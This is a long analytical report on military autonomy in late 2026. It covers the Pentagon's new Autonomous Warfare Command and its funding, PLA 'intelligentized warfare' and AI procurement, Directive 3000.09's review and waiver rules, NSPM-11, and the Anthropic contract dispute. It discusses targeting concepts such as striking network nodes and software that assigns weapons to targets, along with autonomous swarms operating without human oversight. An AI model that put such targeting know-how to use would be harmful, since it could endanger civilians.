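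The idea had several forerunners in 2026. In April, Southern Command set up its own body with nearly the same name, separate from the new one (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star robotics command (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*). Three weeks later, on 29 June, Hegseth put one office in charge of nearly all drone and counter-drone programmes (Inside Unmanned Systems, *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*). The office's responsibilities include underwater vessels, ground robots, swarming software and logistics (Department of War, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*).

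That office now runs Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running DIU, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. They are supposed to bring operators, engineers and companies together in short cycles of testing and redesign, and to move money and decisions closer to front-line units. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat is the best test of whether a drone survives jamming, but if a drone confuses ferries with troop ships, discovering the error in combat could kill civilians.

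Under Hegseth's founding memo, AutoWarCom would decide what uncrewed systems the services need in common and combine the forces they supply, in support of the regional commanders. A battle for Taiwan would remain Indo-Pacific Command's job, so AutoWarCom would not necessarily direct the drones in it. The services would keep their large aircraft programmes, including the Air Force's uncrewed fighters, according to the Russian-language site Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*. The Air Force plans to have at least 500 of these fighters by 2032. In the same article, Mark Cancian of CSIS points out that "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million reconnaissance aircraft, so the command's boundaries will be hard to draw.

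Sources disagree about whether Hegseth needs Congress to create the command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon would seek legislation, and her later article for the same outlet says that a new combatant command requires it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can establish one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The legal analysis is more convincing because it cites the statute. The special powers over money and purchasing, however, probably do need a new law.

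| What the command needs | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal establishment | The president, who must notify Congress | Pentagon aims for initial operation by 1 October 2027 |
| A four-star commander | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | Pentagon plans to send its choice to the president by 7 January 2027 |
| Its own budget and purchasing powers | Probably Congress | Pentagon plans to consult Congress by 31 December |
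| Start-up money | Congress | The expected funding bill has stalled |
| People and equipment | Mainly the services | Each service is to create a component command |

The deadlines come from a one-page memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). West and Strasiser also wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would allow a command to open on time, but a later secretary could take back the delegated powers.

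Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has since indicated that the plan may face difficulty in the annual defence policy bill. The Senate committee's version of the bill would create a comparable command with its own budget line and career fields but narrower purchasing powers, and the House would have to agree to it.

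### Money that may not arrive

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 would raise DAWG's budget from $225.9 million to more than $54 billion, about 240 times as much. With the other budget lines for drones and counter-drone systems, the total is close to $74 billion. Citing the Wall Street Journal, China's state news agency Xinhua reported in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) that the Pentagon wanted to triple its spending on autonomous warfare.

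Nearly all of DAWG's increase depends on a reconciliation bill, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority, so Republicans could have used it without Democratic votes. In October, Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026) reported that AutoWarCom's start-up money was to come from the same source. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that in early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work and said the administration would look for "different vehicles".

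If the $54 billion were lost and not replaced, about $20 billion of the request would remain. The Pentagon now spends about $25 billion, as implied by the requested total of $74 billion being three times current spending. On these rough figures, the largest investment in drones in American history could become a small cut. Congress will more likely find some of the money elsewhere, but a programme whose budget grew tenfold instead of the planned 240-fold would still have to cancel most of its plans.

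To spend this much, DAWG would have to sign contracts for a billion dollars a week. It previously received about $226 million and has never spent a billion in a year. Some of the money could go on drones that are obsolete by the time they arrive, since designs in Ukraine change as fast as the jamming does. The spending would do more good if it went first to factories, components and software, which remain useful after a particular drone becomes obsolete.

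### Will the services cooperate?

The military is mostly adding cheap drones to its costly fleet rather than replacing it. Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and masses of inexpensive ones, and the White House has asked Congress for funding exemptions for a new battleship, according to Defense Daily. A service that has to choose between a warship and several thousand drones will often prefer the warship, because its officers build careers around commanding one. They can also reasonably argue that the warship can sail to Taiwan, while most of the drones would have to be carried there.

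Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls for a New Service?* describes how this can go wrong. Cyber Command leads cyber operations but depends on the services for trained people, and cyber is not the first priority of any service. AutoWarCom would depend on the services for people too. Its own budget and the new career paths Hegseth has ordered would help, but the services would still decide which of their best people to send.

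Creating a headquarters is also easier than changing what units do. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom). The Army's component, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, had no announced leader, base or start date when Military Times asked in October, and a spokesperson could not explain how it would relate to AutoWarCom. The Army had closed its previous Futures Command a year earlier. Critics quoted by Common Dreams see serious flaws in adding a combatant command while the Pentagon is considering cutting others, and Hegseth plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent.

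One strong argument for a central command is that separate services tend to buy drones that cannot share data or take orders from the same software, a problem Replicator ran into. Someone has to set common standards and refuse to pay for drones that don't meet them. But the office that now holds this job is small, and National Law Review expects the services to keep most of the purchasing money. Unless Congress changes that, AutoWarCom's commander will have little power to force the services to buy compatible drones and will often have to persuade them instead.

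## How Chinese military planning is changing

The PLA publishes nothing like Hegseth's memos or the Pentagon's budget request, so outsiders infer its plans from leaders' speeches, officers' articles, purchasing notices and parades. These sources leave little doubt that China wants AI throughout its armed forces, but they reveal much less about which systems work and who would approve an attack.

### Intelligentized warfare

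Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. It follows mechanization and informatization and depends on both. A mechanized coastal battery has modern anti-ship missiles. An informatized one also receives reports of ships from satellites, aircraft and other batteries through a network. Eventually there are more reports than people can read, and the battery needs AI to pick out the ships that matter and match missiles to them.

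Official policy was cautious about the idea at first. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that war was becoming informatized and that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The 2020 edition of the PLA's *Science of Military Strategy* used stronger language, calling intelligentization a "new military revolution", according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. Xi combined the three stages that year in his summary of how the PLA would modernize.

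The term "intelligentization" is still loosely defined. Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, finds it difficult to define precisely and notes that Chinese military writers use it inconsistently. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) describes a continuing Chinese debate about how widespread AI would affect war. An officer who reports progress in intelligentization could therefore be referring to drone swarms or to improvements in warehouse management.

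PLA theorists see modern war as a contest between systems, meaning each side's sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons working together. The aim is to break the enemy's system, which may not require destroying most of its weapons. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, February 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes this as "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing an adversary by striking critical nodes such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. The study cites the Pentagon's view that this is probably the main theory behind China's way of war. Multidomain precision warfare, the related concept that Stokes described to Congress, uses AI to help find the weak points.

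Suppose six American ships and aircraft share everything they detect through one relay aircraft. Shooting down the relay may do more damage than sinking a ship, because the six can no longer combine what they detect. A real network has many more links and backups, so the best target is hard to identify from a map. Software could simulate the loss of each link in turn and rank the results, if Chinese intelligence had mapped the network correctly.

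The PLA would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Zhou Xiaoli of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology has written that an intelligent battlefield network is the foundation of the kill chain. At the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that most public PLA discussions do not explicitly address what happens when data transmission is inadequate, although technical journals contain a good deal of work on bandwidth, delays and interference. If American forces cut the network's links, Chinese commanders would face the same choice as the owner of the jammed drone in the strait.

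### Official texts and officers' articles

Readers can mistake an officer's article in a military newspaper for doctrine, especially in translation, so the table separates the kinds of text that analysts use. The PLA's binding combat regulations are not public.

| Kind of text | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by Xi | His July 2026 call for an "intelligent military system" | The leadership's priorities, with few details |
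| Government white paper | The 2019 defence white paper | The official position, written partly for foreign readers |
| Strategy textbook | *The Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 | What the PLA teaches its officers |
| Article in the military press | An officer's essay on AI and the kill chain | The author's opinion, which the editors found acceptable |
| Technical paper | An algorithm for planning a swarm's path | What researchers are working on |
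| Purchasing request | Software that tracks ships | What some part of the PLA wants to buy |

At the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for unmanned, intelligent forces. The newspaper *People's Navy* then ran a series explaining to naval personnel what he meant, which included *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024). Xi's instruction is Party policy, but the explanation of how such forces would dominate a battlefield is Zhao and Su's work.

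Articles of this kind contain some of the boldest descriptions of autonomy. One from January 2025, by two writers from an air-defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the area around Taiwan, describes a method that works like a taxi app. Headquarters issues a live list of targets instead of assigning a weapon to each one in advance. Software then compares the available weapons, estimates the damage each would do, and assigns the strikes. The article refers to this as "autonomously closing the kill chain". In the American version of this process, CJADC2, a commander approves the match between weapon and target. The passage translated by Wang and colleagues doesn't mention such a step. The article is a sign of interest in a command that would matter in a war over Taiwan, but it doesn't show that the brigade is allowed to work this way.

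An author's rank can also be a poor guide to how much an article reveals about PLA planning. Major General Zeng Haiqing has written that intelligent systems will enable "instant kills" and that cheap drones, ground vehicles and submarines will organize their own mass attacks. He was writing from the Henan Provincial Military District, and such districts mainly handle recruitment, militia and mobilization. His article is good evidence of what a general can say in public, but not of what the PLA's combat units are preparing to do.

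### Thousands of purchasing requests

The PLA's purchasing notices are harder to dismiss as rhetoric, because a unit that publishes one expects companies to bid. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a large language model to find these requests in a larger set of documents, and used the model to translate them into English. They then read a large subset and referred to the original Chinese in their analysis.

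The CSET study covers command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. It found no requests for major weapon systems and largely leaves out robotics and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to examine separately. It is therefore more informative about targeting software than about weapons.

Most of the targeting requests concerned the find, fix and track steps. The PLA wanted software to combine satellite, radar and video data on ships, recognise camouflaged people, and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. A few requests covered assessing damage after a strike. Another was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles, enough to cross the Taiwan Strait.

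Many of the requests targeted American strengths. The PLA worries about US submarines, which are harder to detect than its own, and asked for AI to recognise them from sonar data and to improve torpedo homing. It also sought algorithms to determine satellites' orbits. Some requests went beyond the battlefield. One was for a library of video, audio and images, in at least ten languages, that an "intelligent deepfake system" could use to produce fake footage. Others were for programs that predict political events from news and social media.

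Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is running many cheap experiments, often with companies that have not traditionally supplied it. That seems right, because six months may be enough to build a program that labels ships in satellite images but is very unlikely to be enough to develop, test and field a reliable swarm. Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which limits the PLA's access to new ideas.

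A request does not show that the PLA has a working weapon, because a company must still bid, win, and deliver something that performs in tests, and the PLA must then buy it in quantity and train people to use it. CSET has separately studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. There was fewer than one award for every three requests, but this ratio is not a success rate, because a single project can generate several request documents and the PLA may not announce every award. Of the 1,560 organisations that won a contract, 1,222 won only one, which is consistent with wide experimentation but does not show which products the PLA kept.

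The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a Foreign Affairs essay in which the same three researchers say that the PLA is developing aerial swarms that can independently identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. This claim goes further than the February study, but it still concerns systems in development. Other researchers will also find the evidence difficult to check, since the requests are no longer online. The February study omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, though the researchers invite questions about them.

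### The risks Chinese authors discuss and omit

Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and the military press. Some of the journals belong to PLA institutions, and the others often publish PLA researchers. The team could read only an abstract or summary of many papers, and it had no good way to judge which articles mattered most.

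The articles concentrate on using AI to speed up the kill chain and, less often, on logistics. Yet Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up combat decisions or coordinates many weapons. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since a military has more reason to hide working combat systems than supply systems.

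PLA authors complain that there is too little real-world data, especially for underwater and air combat. They worry that an enemy could plant backdoors, attack computing centres and power plants, or feed false signals to Chinese software. Some warn of "information cocoons", in which officers see only the information a system selects for them, and of AI errors that people overlook because no human would make them. Two authors wrote in 2024 that AI might change the fog of war rather than remove it.

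Most of these are reasons why AI might fail to help the PLA win. Wang and colleagues found much less about dangers that would threaten both sides, such as escalation, political instability and AI acting outside human control. In one article, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology did warn that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make military intervention easier, but they attributed the danger to an "individual hegemonic country", presumably the United States.

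Some Chinese experts do worry about these risks. In another review of Chinese journal articles, CSET found many experts who feared that AI developments in either country could cause unintended escalation. GovWhitePapers' *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, a summary of another study, says that Chinese military theorists acknowledge the danger of machines acting beyond human control. Yuan (2026) describes Chinese debates about the risks of bringing AI into nuclear forces. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA authors may lack interest in such risks, discuss them only in classified journals, or leave them to civilian specialists. Only the first explanation would mean that Chinese planners are neglecting the risks, and the public literature isn't enough to determine which is correct.

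### Parades, swarms and schools

On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed jets. Chinese state media promoted the display as highly intelligentized. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, gave three examples. Only one, uncrewed combat systems, was a weapon. The other two were using simulation to rehearse the parade and using AI to register and monitor equipment.

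A commentator told Global Times (2025), a state-run newspaper, that the parade showed the army's crewed and uncrewed ground forces had reached a "relatively mature stage" in their ability to fight together. But a parade can show only that the vehicles exist and can keep formation on a prepared road with no enemy present. The newspaper also mentioned robot "wolves" taking part in training exercises, which is more useful evidence because soldiers in exercises have tasks to carry out.

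On 25 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed footage of the Atlas drone swarm system and said that one launcher can deploy 48 drones and one command system can coordinate 96. CCTV had earlier reported that researchers had tested swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200. The drones reportedly divide tasks such as reconnaissance among themselves. These reports do not show how the drones perform under jamming, how many reach a defended target, or whether a person selects what they attack.

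One person could probably decide very little when supervising this many drones. If each drone found a possible target every ten minutes, as in the earlier example of a supervisor with 20 drones, a lone operator would have about six seconds for each request with 96 drones and three seconds with 200. Public descriptions do not make clear whether the PLA would assign several people to an Atlas command vehicle or let the software choose targets.

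ISW argues that the PLA is misreading current wars. Small FPV drones flown by human pilots dominate in Ukraine, and neither side uses swarms widely. Yet an article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, cited Ukraine and the Middle East as evidence that AI-driven swarms will come next. ISW attributes this to institutional inertia, arguing that the PLA had invested in swarms and large, sophisticated drones before 2022 and that its officers have little incentive to question that choice.

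The argument is plausible, but a war across the strait would require longer-range drones than Ukraine's front line does, so a preference for larger ones may reflect geography as much as inertia. ISW also cites a Reuters report that China has converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones with automatic flight controls. This example fits the argument poorly, because using old jets to exhaust an enemy's missiles is close to the cost-exchange tactics that ISW says the PLA has downplayed. ISW acknowledges that China's approach may prove the better one, and it lists signs that would indicate a change of direction, such as FPV companies in ordinary brigades and large-scale operator training.

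The PLA is also changing its institutions. In April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force and created an Information Support Force to run its networks. The new force received its own engineering university in June 2025, with ten majors that include big data and the electromagnetic spectrum. A college for unmanned and intelligent engineering followed, according to press reports in September 2026. These changes are probably better evidence of long-term intent than a parade is, because a military trains specialists it expects to need, but they are weak evidence of what the PLA can do now.

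China may eventually create its own version of AutoWarCom. In March 2026, *PLA Daily* published several commentaries on foreign drone forces, including Russia's Rubikon centre, which passes lessons quickly between front-line units and developers. One called separate unmanned forces an "inevitable trend". ISW infers that the PLA is considering a similar organisation, though no official has announced one.

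### Xi's call for an intelligent military system

Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior decision-making body. According to Xinhua's official account, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the military's information network to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also urged the PLA to meet its 2027 goals.

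The published account doesn't define the intelligent system, give a date for it, or mention a person's role in an attack. The word "gradually" suggests that Xi regards the work as unfinished. He mentioned unmanned technology and the network in the same sentence, which fits the PLA's view of war as a contest between systems.

In the same session, Xi demanded the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and a continued fight against corruption. Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command". Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026) reports that he had also linked loyalty to modernization at a meeting with military delegates in March. Xi evidently treats better technology and firmer political control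 as parts of the same programme, though they may impose different requirements on an autonomous weapon.

### Party control as a spur and a brake

Chinese leaders have long doubted their officers' judgement. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot evaluate a situation independently, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Most of these failings concern the decisions that targeting and planning software is supposed to support. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may be particularly interested in such software because Chinese leaders distrust their officers.

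China's lack of combat experience makes AI more attractive to its military. The country last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so almost no serving officer has commanded in one. Simulations with AI opponents can provide some practice, but the lack of combat also limits the data available to train military AI. According to The Decoder, the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, including the electromagnetic signatures of various radars and weapons. Chinese researchers propose to fill such gaps with exercises and synthetic data. However, synthetic data will reproduce its designers' beliefs about war, which few of them can have tested in combat.

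Using software to make up for weak officers is risky because an officer who cannot evaluate a situation will also struggle to tell when the software has evaluated it badly. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College has written that AI models cannot take responsibility, so their users must ask the right questions and understand the models' limits. The PLA says its officers lack much the same skills. Its researchers have proposed standard courses in AI, and such training may help.

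The Party's command system discourages giving machines more freedom. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, explains that a PLA Army commander shares leadership with a political officer, who has a separate chain of command and reports on the commander's loyalty. New rules in July 2025 tightened discipline among political officers, and the Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* predicts that the rules will place more of them in front-line operations. Their presence could help a unit keep fighting if it loses its commander. Placing them there also reflects a wish to have a trusted person present when officers make important decisions. Neither the commander nor the political officer can supervise or recall a swarm that has lost contact.

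On the other hand, an autonomous weapon cannot join a faction, take a bribe or refuse an order out of sympathy with the other side. A leader who fears disloyal officers might therefore prefer a machine that headquarters programmed in advance. Whether the Party encourages or restricts autonomy may depend on whether it fears disobedient commanders more than software that behaves in unintended ways.

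PLA authors seem to have written little on that choice. Wang and colleagues found no articles specifically about "politically reliable" AI, even though China's civilian authorities closely regulate the political content of AI. They suggest that PLA authors may assume any military system already meets the Party's requirements. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that must not insult the PLA but less safe for a weapon, because software that makes no political errors can still mistake a ferry for a destroyer.

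The most likely compromise is to automate headquarters work first. Software that gathers reports, predicts the enemy's moves and sends recommendations upwards lets senior leaders supervise more of the battle themselves and depend less on junior officers, without giving weapons much autonomy. Many of the requests in the CSET study are for such software, and Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to human control over weapons, according to Taipei Times (2025). However, the compromise might break down if communications failed during a war, whatever the Party had preferred in peacetime.

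Xi Jinping's purges have left the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with fewer experienced commanders, so it has a greater need for advice from AI and fewer people with the standing to reject that advice. The Institute for the Study of War counts more than 100 senior officials expelled since 2022 and reports that the Central Military Commission has shrunk from seven members to two, one of whom is Xi. About 60% of the purged senior officials came from the PLA's operational side rather than its political side.

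The PLA may still be able to fight despite these problems. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) describes a range of specialist opinion, from those who think the PLA's organisation and culture will defeat it to those who believe it could already seize Taiwan against American opposition. The purges may even help by removing corrupt officers who bought equipment that didn't work, which would help explain why Xi asked in July for better supervision of major projects.

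The Chinese military can learn from a failed swarm exercise only if somebody reports the failure, and an officer who says that one of Xi Jinping's priorities is not working takes a considerable personal risk. The Institute for the Study of War has found that the Russian military discouraged bad news in this way and was slow to learn from the war in Ukraine as a result. If the same happens in China, its leaders could go to war with more confidence in their autonomous systems than the engineers who built them have.

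## American rules on autonomous weapons

American policy allows autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 sets out a procedure for approving them, and an approved weapon may select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that some news reports have wrongly described the policy as a ban. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

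The directive's public text does not state that an operator is always in the loop, and people can meet its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" before they launch the weapon. Officials sometimes suggest otherwise. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official claimed in 2026 that the directive maintains that an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

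American officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. They have said that it may have to develop them if its competitors do.

### Which weapons need senior review

Suppose the Navy wants a swarm of 40 drones that can hunt Chinese warships in the Taiwan Strait without a radio link. A commander would give the swarm an area and a list of warship classes, release it for two hours, and let software divide the targets among the drones. No operator would choose the individual ships, so the swarm would be an autonomous weapon.

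Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless an exemption applies. The U.S. Department of Defense lists four kinds of weapon that can skip this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.
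- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

Phalanx fits the exemption for defending crewed ships. The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at equipment, so a supervised gun that selected people as targets would need senior review even if it guarded a base.

The swarm fits none of the four exemptions because it goes out to find and attack targets. The Navy could avoid the review by building drones that can attack only a flotilla an operator has selected. But if that flotilla scattered or turned out to be a decoy, the drones would have to wait for new instructions, which jamming might block.

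The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a body of officials, can advise on whether a weapon needs review when a service or agency asks. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must also require a written record when officials decide that a weapon is exempt. But a programme office that wrongly classifies its own weapon might never ask for the group's advice.

### Two reviews before a commander gets the weapon

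Senior officials must approve the swarm twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development usually begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
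| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Safety and security | The design makes failures unlikely and limits the damage | Safeguards against failure, tampering and cyberattack are in place, with monitoring for new problems |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
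| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a final review |

Before development, the officials must also verify that the swarm will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further operator input. A jammed swarm can't contact an operator, so when its two hours run out the drones would have to stop attacking, perhaps by ditching in the sea.

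It is harder to check whether the design accounts for risks to ships that aren't targets. Suppose the drones inspect 200 civilian ships during a mission and mistake 1% of them for warships. The swarm would attack two civilian ships on average. If engineers reduced the error rate to 0.1%, and the errors were independent, the swarm would still attack at least one civilian ship in nearly a fifth of missions. The directive sets no maximum for unintended attacks. It calls for "acceptable levels" of them while the weapon still achieves its mission, and leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

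Testers would have to try the swarm against an opponent who adapts and uses decoys, such as the radar reflectors and false heat sources that Chinese militia vessels might carry. They must also look for behaviour that emerges only when the drones work together. If one drone reports a decoy to the other 39 as a destroyer, for example, the whole swarm could be wasted on it instead of a single drone.

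The requirement for quick reprogramming may conflict with the requirement for review. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Retraining the drones to ignore a new decoy would probably fall within the original approval. Adding the civilian ferries that China plans to requisition as troop carriers would probably require new approvals, because it changes the targets and greatly increases the danger to civilians. Engineers in Ukraine retrain software on fresh combat footage, and the Pentagon would struggle to match their pace if it had to repeat both reviews for each major change.

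Experiments with prototypes can begin before either review. The directive separates testing and exercises from fielding, which means making a weapon available for operational use. Project Agincourt is supposed to test uncrewed systems in combat where possible, and the directive does not directly address combat tests. A combat mission looks like operational use even if the Pentagon calls it a test, so an autonomous weapon should pass the fielding review first.

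All the reviewers work for the Pentagon, and the directive does not require them to publish their decisions. The procedure is still some restraint, because a programme's supporters must make their case to three senior officials who will share the blame if the weapon kills civilians.

### Waivers and what Congress learns

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgency or set a time limit on a waiver. If an invasion of Taiwan seemed weeks away, the vice chairman could request a waiver for the swarm and the deputy secretary could grant it.

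The waiver would remove the senior approvals and their checklists, but the separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgment would still apply. The Navy would therefore have to design the swarm to allow for appropriate human judgment, though no senior official would have to verify that it had done so.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate its duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

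The notice requirement makes secret waivers harder but doesn't let Congress stop a waiver in advance. If the Pentagon had waived the reviews for a swarm on the first day of the 38-day campaign against Iran, Congress might not have been notified until about a week before the campaign ended.

The requirement also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by issuing a new edition. If the Pentagon abolished the senior review, however, there would be nothing to waive and the requirement would have no effect. A 2023 law would still require the secretary to notify the committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Another law requires annual reports to the committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

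### The 2023 revision and the Political Declaration

The review procedure dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision mostly clarified it. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and the working group. Breaking Defense found that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

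The revision made the directive more explicit about AI. AI inside a weapon must go through rigorous tests of its own. NOTUS writes that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways to test it, but this is true at most of targeting software that is not part of a weapon.

In November 2023, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments. It asks governments to keep their use of military AI within international law and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, including weapons. It also asks them to test systems for well-defined uses, train their operators, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

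By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to the Congressional Research Service. China was not one of them. The declaration's main provisions resemble those of Directive 3000.09, so it committed the United States to little beyond existing Pentagon policy. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

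### The memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and accuses competitors of using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. It replaces President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and orders national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

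The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September. The update is to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep or abolish the senior reviews, and it does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Some of the memorandum's other requirements could restrict autonomy. All AI that the agencies adopt must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The jammed swarm would have trouble meeting that standard because nobody could monitor or correct it after launch. The Pentagon could argue that a time limit and a restricted area are enough control, but the definition more naturally describes a system that someone can still communicate with.

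The Pentagon had published no revised directive by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. The 2023 edition is still the latest public text, and any changes to it are unknown. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so even a published directive might not contain all the rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the Pentagon was considering for the update, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any policy to be out of date within six months and wanted it to account for what adversaries were doing. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for failures that would lose a battle, but a commander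 under pressure may find it easier to tolerate mistakes that mainly harm civilians.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with firms that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. When Trump signed the memorandum, the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic over who decides how the military may use a company's AI.

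### The Anthropic dispute

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic later loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited the military from using the model in lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term; Anthropic refused on 26 February.

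Hegseth's order covered AI vendors in general, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Competitors seeking new Pentagon contracts would therefore face the same demand, and any that accepted it without reservation would have no contractual right to keep their models out of autonomous weapons.

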